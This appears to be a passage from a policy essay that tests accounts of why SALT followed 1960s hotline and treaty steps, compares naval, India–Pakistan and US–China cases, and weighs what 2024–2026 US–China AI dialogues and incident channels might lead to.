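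TIME expected progress on the treaty to improve an already promising atmosphere in Helsinki. It may have, but the talks were already under way. The superpowers' ratification had a clearer effect on other countries. Ninety had signed by late 1969 but only 22 had ratified, partly because countries wanted to see what Washington and Moscow would do. The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others, and had it by March 1970. Quester's *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* records that the superpowers deposited their ratifications jointly. The countries that ratified that winter may have wanted to see missile talks, but they did so before SALT had limited any missiles.

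### Article VI during and after SALT

When the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, it declared that effective measures on the arms race and nuclear disarmament must follow "as soon as possible". In December 1969, a month after SALT opened, the Assembly appealed to the superpowers to stop testing and deploying new strategic weapons while they negotiated, but neither stopped. Countries that had already signed the treaty had given up much of their leverage, since they could no longer withhold their signatures.

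Article VI contained no numbers, so it could not help the SALT delegations choose a limit, but it helped them describe what they had done. The ABM Treaty's preamble refers to Article VI and repeats most of a sentence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's preamble, in which the parties declare their intention to end the arms race "at the earliest possible date". The superpowers had extended that sentence in May 1968, at Yugoslavia's suggestion, to cover nuclear disarmament. The SALT negotiators added "reductions in strategic arms". Soviet negotiators thus accepted in a preamble in 1972 something close to what they had kept out of Article VI four years earlier.

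At the first review conference, in 1975, American and Soviet delegates pointed to SALT as evidence that they were keeping their promise. The year before, the superpowers had agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 strategic missiles and bombers each. Mexico and other countries were not satisfied, and proposed a protocol that would halve this ceiling once enough countries had joined the treaty. Neither superpower accepted it.

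## Rivals that took small steps without limits, and limits without small steps

No one can test directly whether SALT would have happened without the hotline or the test ban, so the nearest substitute is to look at other cases. The table sorts five by whether the rivals had made small agreements first and whether they then limited their arms. A small agreement here puts no cap on the main weapons in the rivalry; examples are a hotline or a promise to give notice of missile tests. An arms limit is a binding cap on the number or size of those weapons.

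| | Rivals agreed arms limits | Rivals agreed no arms limits |
|---|---|---|
| Small agreements came first | United States and Soviet Union, 1963–72 | India and Pakistan since 1971; United States and China since 1998 |
| No small agreements came first | United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, 1921–22 | United States and Soviet Union, 1946 |

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union, which had none yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first, and the plan failed. After this failed attempt at one large step, the two governments took four small ones and reached limits in 1972. This contrast supports the step-by-step account, but it also supports the parity-and-cost account, because the Soviet Union had gone from no bombs to about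 1,500 ICBMs by then.

### Battleships in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning more battleships than they could easily afford. Britain had large war debts, many members of the US Congress wanted to cut naval building, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. One aim of the Washington Naval Treaty, according to its preamble in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), was "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament".

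Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, many of them still under construction. Five governments signed the treaty twelve weeks later. It set these ceilings, in tons:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
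| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first three countries' shares come to 5:5:3. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives 15:15:10, which slightly overstates Japan's share. According to the museum, Japan accepted the smaller share because Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet, the main threat to Japan in the Pacific. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific.

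Intelligence helped settle the ratio. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American total, but American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and learned that Japan would accept 60 per cent rather than let the conference fail. This allowed Hughes to hold out for 60 per cent. He had proposed roughly that figure on the first day, before the most important telegrams, so the codebreaking probably improved Washington's terms rather than making the treaty possible.

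The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide in a shipyard, so a government could expect to notice serious cheating without much access to its rival's territory. Fixed missile silos were similarly hard to hide once satellites could photograph them.

The five governments agreed to naval limits without first agreeing on hotlines, notice of manoeuvres or similar measures for their navies. But all five had fought on the same side in the First World War, Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and Washington and Tokyo had exchanged notes in 1908 about respecting each other's possessions in the Pacific. Four of the five also signed a treaty promising to consult one another over disputes in the region, but they did so at the same conference that produced the naval limits.

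The treaty's battleship limits stayed in force for more than thirteen years, though a supporter of small steps might argue that limits reached so quickly do not last. The treaty set no ceiling on the number of cruisers, and the navies began to compete in those instead, much as the superpowers later competed in MIRVs. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934. Michael Wheeler concludes in *International Security Negotiations* (2006) that the interwar naval treaties did not prevent major arms races. But SALT I left similar gaps, even though it followed nine years of small agreements.

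### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have been making small agreements for more than half a century and have never capped their nuclear forces. These are the main measures:

| Measure | What it provides | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotline, 1971 | A direct line between the heads of military operations | The two officers used it on 10 May 2025 to agree to stop fighting |
| Non-attack agreement, December 1988 | No attacks on nuclear facilities, and an exchange of lists of them every 1 January | The exchange took place in January 2026 for the 35th year running |
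| Lahore memorandum, February 1999 | Talks on nuclear doctrine, and notice of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents | By May the two armies were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir |
| Missile-test agreement, October 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | It leaves out cruise missiles, and India accidentally fired one into Pakistan in March 2022 |

The two governments also agreed in 2004 to set up a hotline between their foreign ministries. The promises made at Lahore outlasted the fighting at Kargil, but the governments took six years to formalize the one on missile tests and eight years to formalize the one on nuclear accidents.

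The non-attack agreement has the clearest record of survival. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended the treaty under which it shares the Indus rivers with Pakistan. In May the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. Yet their diplomats exchanged lists of nuclear installations as usual on 1 January 2026, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, adds that they did so simultaneously in the two capitals.

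Exchanging lists of nuclear facilities requires India and Pakistan to give up very little, which helps explain why the practice has survived and why it has built so little trust. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, each government has questioned whether the other's list is complete. India has repeatedly proposed extending the ban on attacks to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has refused. NTI thinks India's own draft nuclear doctrine makes such an extension less likely, because the doctrine relies on threatening unacceptable damage.

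Another small agreement gave Pakistan reason to be suspicious of India. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly promised not to develop, possess or use chemical weapons. India declared a stockpile five years later, when it joined the worldwide ban on such weapons.

The main obstacles to nuclear limits between India and Pakistan are India's concern about China and Pakistan's weaker conventional forces. India also builds its forces with China in mind, so a ceiling that suited it against Pakistan alone might leave it exposed to China. Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistan proposed a package of restraints on nuclear, missile and conventional forces, but India did not accept it.

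This case also fits poorly with the parity-and-cost account. Public estimates in 2025 put each country's arsenal at 170 to 180 warheads, but this rough parity has not produced limits, even with hotlines and regular exchanges already in place.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have set up several channels and rules for their armed forces since 1998:

- 1998: a telephone link between the presidents, and regular talks on safety at sea and in the air
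- 2008: the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries
- 2014: two voluntary memoranda, one on notice of major military activities and one on safe behaviour when ships or aircraft meet
- 2015: additions to the memoranda, covering encounters in the air and the use of the telephone link in a crisis
- 2020: a working group on crisis communication

*Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) describes most of the incidents below. The last one comes from Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

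| Incident | Contact between the two governments |
|---|---|
| US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Jiang Zemin does not take President Clinton's first call; a later call eases the crisis |
| Chinese and American aircraft collide near Hainan, 2001 | American officials cannot reach the foreign ministry for at least 12 hours |
| Chinese vessels shadow the USNS Impeccable, 2009 | The message passes through the US embassy and the Chinese foreign ministry before it reaches the military |
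| Chinese navy seizes an American underwater drone, 2016 | Neither side appears to use the defence link |
| Unrest at the US Capitol, January 2021 | The top American general calls his Chinese counterpart to reassure him |
| US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon, 2023 | The Chinese defence minister declines the American defence secretary's call |

The Pacific Forum (2022) reports that the silence after the 2001 collision lasted 24 hours and that there was apparently no contact over the drone.

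Direct contact worked promptly in only one of these six incidents. The full record is probably better, because refused calls are more likely to make news than routine ones. Officials in both countries have called the rules for encounters effective, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) reports at least nine unsafe incidents between U.S. and Chinese aircraft over the South China Sea from March to May 2020.

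Witherspoon and colleagues give several reasons for the unanswered calls. The original rules for the defence link called for 48 hours' notice, with a faster procedure for emergencies. During a crisis, Chinese officers are not allowed to speak to a foreign military until party leaders have agreed what to say. Many Chinese specialists want to prevent crises, and suspect that Washington is interested in managing them because it expects to keep provoking them near China's coast. Washington and Beijing also have no shared experience comparable to the Cuban crisis, which the Soviet Union and the United States went through before setting up their hotline.

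China tends to suspend military contacts during a confrontation and negotiate new ones afterwards, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. For instance, talks on the presidential link began after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. After nearly three decades, China and the United States are still working on how to communicate in a crisis. In September 2026 their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that it discussed additional channels. The maritime safety talks that began in 1998 continued in Shanghai later that month, according to the Global Times' *China, US militaries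 hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

None of this has led to nuclear limits. *Of nuclear arms and men* (The Irish Times, 2026) notes that China has long argued its arsenal is too far behind the American and Russian ones to join arms talks. China wants the two larger powers to cut first. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) puts the Chinese stockpile at about 620 warheads and cites a US forecast of more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. The American stockpile is around 3,700. Moscow made a similar complaint in the 1960s, when it was behind in missile launchers, so China's refusal fits the parity-and-cost account well.

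China also worries about what limits would reveal. Its officials have told American counterparts that greater openness would expose the weaknesses of an inferior force. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, add that China takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arms control arrangements but avoids agreements with the United States that limit particular weapons. China therefore objects only to certain kinds of arms control agreement.

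The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026. Trump hoped to replace it with an agreement that included China, and took the idea to a three-way summit in Shenzhen that November. Feng argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks to win American concessions. If so, small steps could become a substitute for limits. By 20 November, Trump had lowered expectations, according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard to achieve* (2026). The three governments now plan to discuss nuclear risk reduction, a more modest subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

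### Case studies of negotiating with adversaries

Researchers who study early partial measures usually take their cases from the Cold War. McDonnell picked three cases from all the significant American attempts to cooperate with a great power rival on nuclear security, aiming to include both failure and success. One was President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, which would have let each superpower fly over the other's territory. Moscow rejected it within two weeks. The others were the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the understanding about nuclear sharing in NATO.

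McDonnell finds that the two failures did little lasting harm, and that lessons from the moratorium helped determine the scope of the 1963 test ban. But McDonnell chose early cases partly in the belief that officials were then learning by doing, so the choice of cases partly explains the finding that they learned by experiment. None of the three cases was an attempt to cap strategic arms, and all three involved the same two governments.

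Michael Wheeler covers a wider range of negotiations, from the Baruch Plan through nuclear testing and non-proliferation to the strategic arms treaties, including a large failure as well as the successes. These negotiations are still not independent tests of the same idea, because the officials in each one knew what had happened in the earlier ones.

Witherspoon and colleagues studied unofficial dialogues, hotlines and risk reduction centres because they thought these had laid the groundwork for a more stable US–Soviet relationship. All their Cold War examples therefore come from a rivalry that later limited its arms. They report one personal link between the first small agreement and SALT. Colonel Charles Fitzgerald, the first director of the American end of the hotline, later worked as a translator in the SALT I negotiations. He believed that early successes like the hotline could lead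 to closer ties, and even favoured exchanges of military personnel. As a translator, he was well placed to see whether earlier contacts had made the talks easier, but he had no say in how many launchers to allow.

Some analysts recommend building up from small measures with China. Emma Ashford, in the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021), advises governments to use each agreement to obtain the next. She argues that the Cold War was calmest during periods of détente and confidence-building measures, and most dangerous when both sides built up their forces. But the calm may have made the measures possible, rather than the reverse. Ashford also acknowledges that such efforts with China have had limited success. Of four high-level dialogues that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in 2017, only one met the following year, and by 2019 all four had effectively ended.

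Kühn and Williams would start with informal rules about dangerous military behaviour, because China will not accept verifiable limits on its nuclear weapons. They hope these rules could serve as a bridge until formal limits become possible again. This hope is reasonable, but they give no example of such rules leading a reluctant power to accept limits.

### What five cases can settle

The Washington treaty shows that rivals can limit their arms without first making small agreements. Britain and the United States also limited their warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, less than three years after their war ended. Neither case shows that the United States and the Soviet Union could have done without small steps in the 1960s, because they had nuclear weapons, a much deeper hostility and, on the Soviet side, a closed society.

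India and Pakistan, like the United States and China, show that small agreements are not enough to guarantee strategic arms limits within a generation. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities since 1992, and the American and Chinese presidents have had a telephone link since 1998. Neither pair has agreed to limits, though either still could. SALT I, by contrast, came nine years after the US–Soviet hotline agreement.

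It is much harder to say whether small steps raise the odds of limits, because the result depends on how one debatable case is classified. In the table, one of the three rivalries with small agreements led to limits, as did one of the two without them, which might suggest that small steps lower the chances. But if the wartime alliance and the notes of 1908 count as small agreements, the Washington treaty moves to the top row. Two of the four cases with small steps then led to limits, and the only case without them did not.

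Governments choose which agreements to attempt, so small agreements may also be most common in the hardest rivalries. If so, a low success rate would be weak evidence about whether small agreements helped.

A fair test would compare rivals with similar balances of power, similar costs and weapons that are equally easy to count, only some of whom had made small agreements. These five cases differ in all of those respects. The balance of power, for example, ranged from near parity in ICBMs between the superpowers when SALT opened, to Japan's acceptance of three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, to China's present arsenal of about a sixth as many warheads as the United States has. If China accepts limits once its arsenal has grown, the reason could be either decades of hotlines and safety talks, as the step-by-step account holds, or the larger arsenal, as the parity-and-cost account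 holds.

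## The small US–China steps on AI and what is claimed for them

Since 2024, the United States and China have held talks about the dangers of AI, made similar statements about human control and promised to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not limited AI or each other's nuclear forces. People who argue over where these steps will lead often cite the Cold War hotline or the treaties of the 1960s, but few explain why they think SALT happened.

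### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) says the two sides agreed to discuss their concerns and compare how they handle AI risks at home, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems.

The delegations were poorly matched. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recall that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

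That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government signed anything.

The talks resumed only under Donald Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. If they are right, the talks resumed because of a new danger rather than the experience of Geneva.

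Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the two governments described the results differently.

| Meeting | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models away from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| Washington, September | A Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
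| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions, with no autonomous AI in major military actions | Closer coordination on AI safety risks, and AI always under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the September texts together. They agree on almost everything except the name for AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

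The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general but does not mention military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military rule would work.

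These steps went ahead despite serious disputes. On 8 September, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models. Washington also tightened export limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union likewise signed treaties in the 1960s while at odds over Vietnam.

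### The November exchange and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the dialogue, and no clear English-language report of a separate session seems to have appeared by 5 December. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation there as the exchange.

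Bessent leads the American side, and his counterpart in September was He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. China's commerce ministry said the two men held the first AI dialogue as part of their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander mention a July rumour that Beijing might instead send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body.

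This arrangement leaves out the Chinese office that deals with arms control. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control has AI among its responsibilities, and that Washington has no single office of that kind. In the 1960s, ACDA officials worked first on the test ban and later on the American position for missile talks. The AI talks show little sign of such continuity. White House and State Department officials led the American team in Geneva, and the Treasury took over two years later under a different president.

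The incident channel does not appear to be working yet. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 hotline memorandum, by comparison, specified the cable route, the languages and each government's duty to deliver messages promptly.

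None of these steps limits what either country may build, train or deploy. The governments have published no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty for breaking a promise. The promise of human control is also vague. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both countries could use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy for their machines.

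### Confidence-building for its own sake

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the dialogue and channel as voluntary confidence-building measures and argues that they are not arms control. They would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

This classification is based on the terms of the agreements and does not depend on any of the three accounts of SALT. A channel that prevents one accidental clash is worth setting up, whether or not it leads to limits. Lonergan also notes that both governments worry about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that in 2021 China warned of "strategic miscalculation" from military AI. The shared-causes account would begin its explanation with such common worries.

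*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, advises Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. Building such habits is one way the small agreements of the 1960s might have helped SALT, so the advice is compatible with the step-by-step account. But it does not depend on that account, since governments used to talking may handle an emergency better even if they never agree on limits.

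Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take their model from the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese militaries began in 1998. They conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value. The maritime talks are good evidence for this because they still take place. But they have not produced arms limits in 28 years, which is reason for caution about expecting more from an AI dialogue.

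Another proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would keep the channel working through routine technical exchanges. The channel would be voluntary and would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state actors. Clearly hostile acts by either government would be handled elsewhere. This distinction may be hard to apply, because in the first minutes of an incident neither government may know whether it is a malfunction or an attack.

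It is also unclear whether officials would use the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two countries could easily set up a notification system as a confidence-building measure, but doubts that it would reduce competition between them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also reports his concern that the system leaves out private companies, which build the most advanced models. In the 1960s the governments owned the missiles, so a leader who used the hotline could also give the orders. An official who receives an AI alert may first have to ask a company what its model is doing.

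### Parallel precautions or mutual limits

MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing models for particular dangers, such as helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and ways of reducing those dangers. The dialogue would not be a negotiation, and neither government would take a precaution only because the other had agreed to take it too. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out a binding treaty, and even shared norms, as goals.

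They support this by arguing that Biden and Xi each wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons for their own, perhaps similar, reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and where to say so in their 2024 statement. This is the shared-causes account applied to a recent case. It is plausible because neither leader would gain much by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

Elsewhere they rely on a different account without defending it. They write that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might "eventually" enter the dialogue, once confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". This resembles the version of the step-by-step account in which small agreements lead to larger ones by building trust. The American record gives that version little support, since Nixon's officials opened SALT without much confidence in Soviet intentions.

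Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, is more ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U ...". He also supports tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, but would leave those controls out of the safety talks.

McGuire's combination would require China to accept limits while the United States was trying to keep it behind. Under the parity-and-cost account, a weaker power refuses such terms, as the Soviet Union did when Johnson proposed a freeze in 1964. China might still accept if the limits dealt with a danger that worried it more than falling behind, which would fit the shared-causes account. In the remarks that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, no one argues for either reading of the 1960s.

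At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. His objection concerns present conditions and does not depend on what caused SALT. But it assumes, as the shared-causes account does, that governments need a similar view of a danger before they can agree to limit it.

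According to China Daily, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents and expand the arrangement gradually. Each stage of that plan would involve sharing slightly more information. Limits would require governments to give up something they want, and the hotline's success does not show that the United States and the Soviet Union became more willing to do so.

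### "Talk, but don't sign anything"

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the free-market think tank R Street published just before the Beijing summit, supports conversation and voluntary norms but warns against formal commitments. It argues that the Moscow–Washington hotline was valuable for communication in crises, not for producing arms control treaties.

The judgement is probably right about the hotline, but R Street gives no evidence for it. It is consistent with both the parity-and-cost account and the shared-causes account, since neither includes the hotline among the causes of SALT.

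R Street's main fear, however, is that productive dialogues can "drift into binding constraints", and it notes that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began as talks. If talks tend to become treaties, something like the step-by-step account must be true, although R Street considers the result harmful. R Street cannot easily claim both that the most famous channel of the Cold War did not lead to treaties and that a similar channel for AI might.

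The naval treaty is also a weak example of drift, because the five governments met specifically to negotiate limits.

R Street's argument about cheating is stronger. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention, which had no verification system. R Street expects the same problem with AI because a research programme that complied with a treaty would look much like one that violated it. But R Street's list of examples omits SALT I, which relied on satellites that could count missile silos. The comparison suggests that the danger lies in signing limits that nobody can check.

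### The hotline as a model

Christian Ruhl, a researcher who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, argued for an AI hotline two years before the US and China agreed to set up their channel. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposes copying two US–Soviet agreements, the 1963 hotline and the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement. Copying the 1971 agreement could lead to a promise to notify the other country of major AI training runs or of new military systems that use AI.

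Ruhl acknowledges that the effect of hotlines is hard to measure, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can rerun history without hotlines. He claims that a hotline can stop an accident from escalating, which can be true even if it doesn't lead to limits.

His second model is harder to apply, because the 1971 agreement came out of SALT. Notice of training runs might therefore be something the United States and China could agree on during serious negotiations, rather than as a first step towards them.

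Ruhl also credits the Cuban missile crisis with creating the culture of crisis communication between Washington and Moscow. This fits the shared-causes account better than the step-by-step one, because the hotline followed a scare that both sides shared. He would like the United States and China to build such a culture without waiting for a crisis, but there is no example of that from the 1960s.

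Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* treats it as settled that the Pugwash conferences of scientists helped achieve the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty, and presents a new exchange on AI as a similar effort. There is some evidence that Pugwash carried American ideas about missile defence to Soviet scientists. But the conferences began in 1957, before any of the agreements. If they influenced all three treaties, they were a shared cause, and their influence does not show that the first two treaties led to the ABM Treaty.

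### How officials and scholars in China describe the steps

Chinese officials have not presented the dialogue as a route to limits. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, and described talks with Washington as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He made no claim about the 1960s, and his answer does not depend on any of the accounts of that period.

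The ministry's arms control officials speak more directly about the military dangers of AI. In June, Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. China also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two governments can set up an incident channel without first trusting each other, as long as they accept that they have "shared vulnerabilities". The shared-causes account rests on the same reasoning, which the hotline's use in June 1967 supports for emergencies. By contrast, George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Neither man offers a historical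 argument, but Chen's view, like the Brookings proposal for eventual red lines, depends on trust.

Jiang's proposals go further than a channel and include a military hotline for AI incidents and red lines against AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who took part in the same US–China dialogue of experts, would allow only humans to authorize the start of AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Neither government has endorsed these ideas. Both sets of proposals address dangers the two countries share and could help either country even if the other refused to limit its AI models.

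A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda, which has left the United States to propose many of the topics. Its writer fears that rivalry will overshadow the dialogue unless both governments match their policies to their stated aims.

That rivalry includes a dispute over whether China should be allowed to catch up. Bessent said in May that the United States could talk to China about AI because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Beijing objects to measures that would keep it from closing the gap, much as Gromyko complained in 1967 that Washington wanted to preserve the existing strategic situation. Bessent may be right that the leading country can safely talk, but the parity-and-cost account is about a further step, in which the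 country that is behind agrees to limits.

China is catching up quickly on benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals, compared with about 15 per cent earlier in the year. If parity was what mattered in the 1960s, China should become more willing to discuss limits as the gap closes, whether or not anyone uses the incident channel. But benchmark scores are only one measure, and two countries with equally capable models could have very different numbers of chips to run them on, just as the superpowers had nearly equal numbers of ICBMs in 1969 but very unequal numbers of warheads.

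## What the 1960s suggest about designing first AI agreements

Suppose a government wants limits on AI but can so far get only small agreements with another country. If the step-by-step account is right, it should choose agreements that make later limits possible. If the parity-and-cost account is right, it should value small agreements only for their direct benefits and prepare for a time when both countries want limits. If the shared-causes account is right, it should look for dangers that both governments already want to contain.

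Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, lean towards the step-by-step view. They call arms control path dependent, because rules on one weapon often build on earlier rules for a related one. They say ancient prohibitions on poison helped lead to the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the ban on landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. As evidence, these examples have the same weakness as the 1960s treaties, because governments that dislike cruel weapons might have signed the later bans even without the earlier ones.

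### Five possible first steps

| First step on AI | What it would copy | Evidence that this helped SALT | Main difference for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact channel | The 1963 hotline | Weak: leaders used it in the 1967 war, but it removed no obstacle to missile talks | Companies hold most of the facts about an incident |
| Joint work on verification | The 1958 experts' talks on detecting nuclear tests | Weak: satellites could already count silos | Most of the tools do not exist yet |
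| Permanent negotiating staffs | ACDA and the Committee of Principals | Moderate: they drafted much of the American position, but Nixon and Kissinger made the central bargain | Neither government has an office clearly in charge |
| Clause promising talks by a set date | Article VI, which had no date | Weak to moderate: the treaty provided an occasion to announce talks | A two-country deal has no other signatories to satisfy |
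| Deal against misuse by third parties | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Good evidence that rivals act on a common danger, weak evidence that this leads to limits | Anyone can copy software |

A contact channel is the easiest of these to set up, so creating one reveals little about either government's intentions. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, point out that governments can join a confidence-building measure without much trust and leave it in protest at a rival's behaviour. Staying in during a crisis is more informative. Under a Cold War arrangement, Russia kept sending the United States information about missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine.

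Shoker and colleagues also propose that countries exchange the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and of evaluations, which measure what it can do. The results can describe a model's abilities without revealing how its developer built it. They could give two governments common evidence about a danger, which matters most if the shared-causes account is right. But testers can test only a small part of what a large model might do, and the companies that own the models would have to take part.

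Permanent staffs did more than the hotline to prepare agreements in the 1960s. The clearest example is ACDA, which had a test ban text ready. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds no comparable office for AI in either the United States or China. Several American bodies are competing to run model evaluations. In Beijing, seven ministries and agencies, the military, and new technical networks have a stake. New staffs would also need people who understand chips and models. Negotiators would depend on AI companies for facts, much as Soviet diplomats depended on military officers.

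A clause promising talks could improve on Article VI by naming a date. A date helped Johnson get a public promise from Moscow in June 1968, though only once Moscow was nearly ready. Article VI was also a response to countries that wanted something in return for giving up nuclear weapons. A purely US–China agreement would include no such countries, so the clause would put less pressure on either government. It would put more pressure on them in a wider agreement in which other countries were asked to accept, for example, controls on where AI chips may go.

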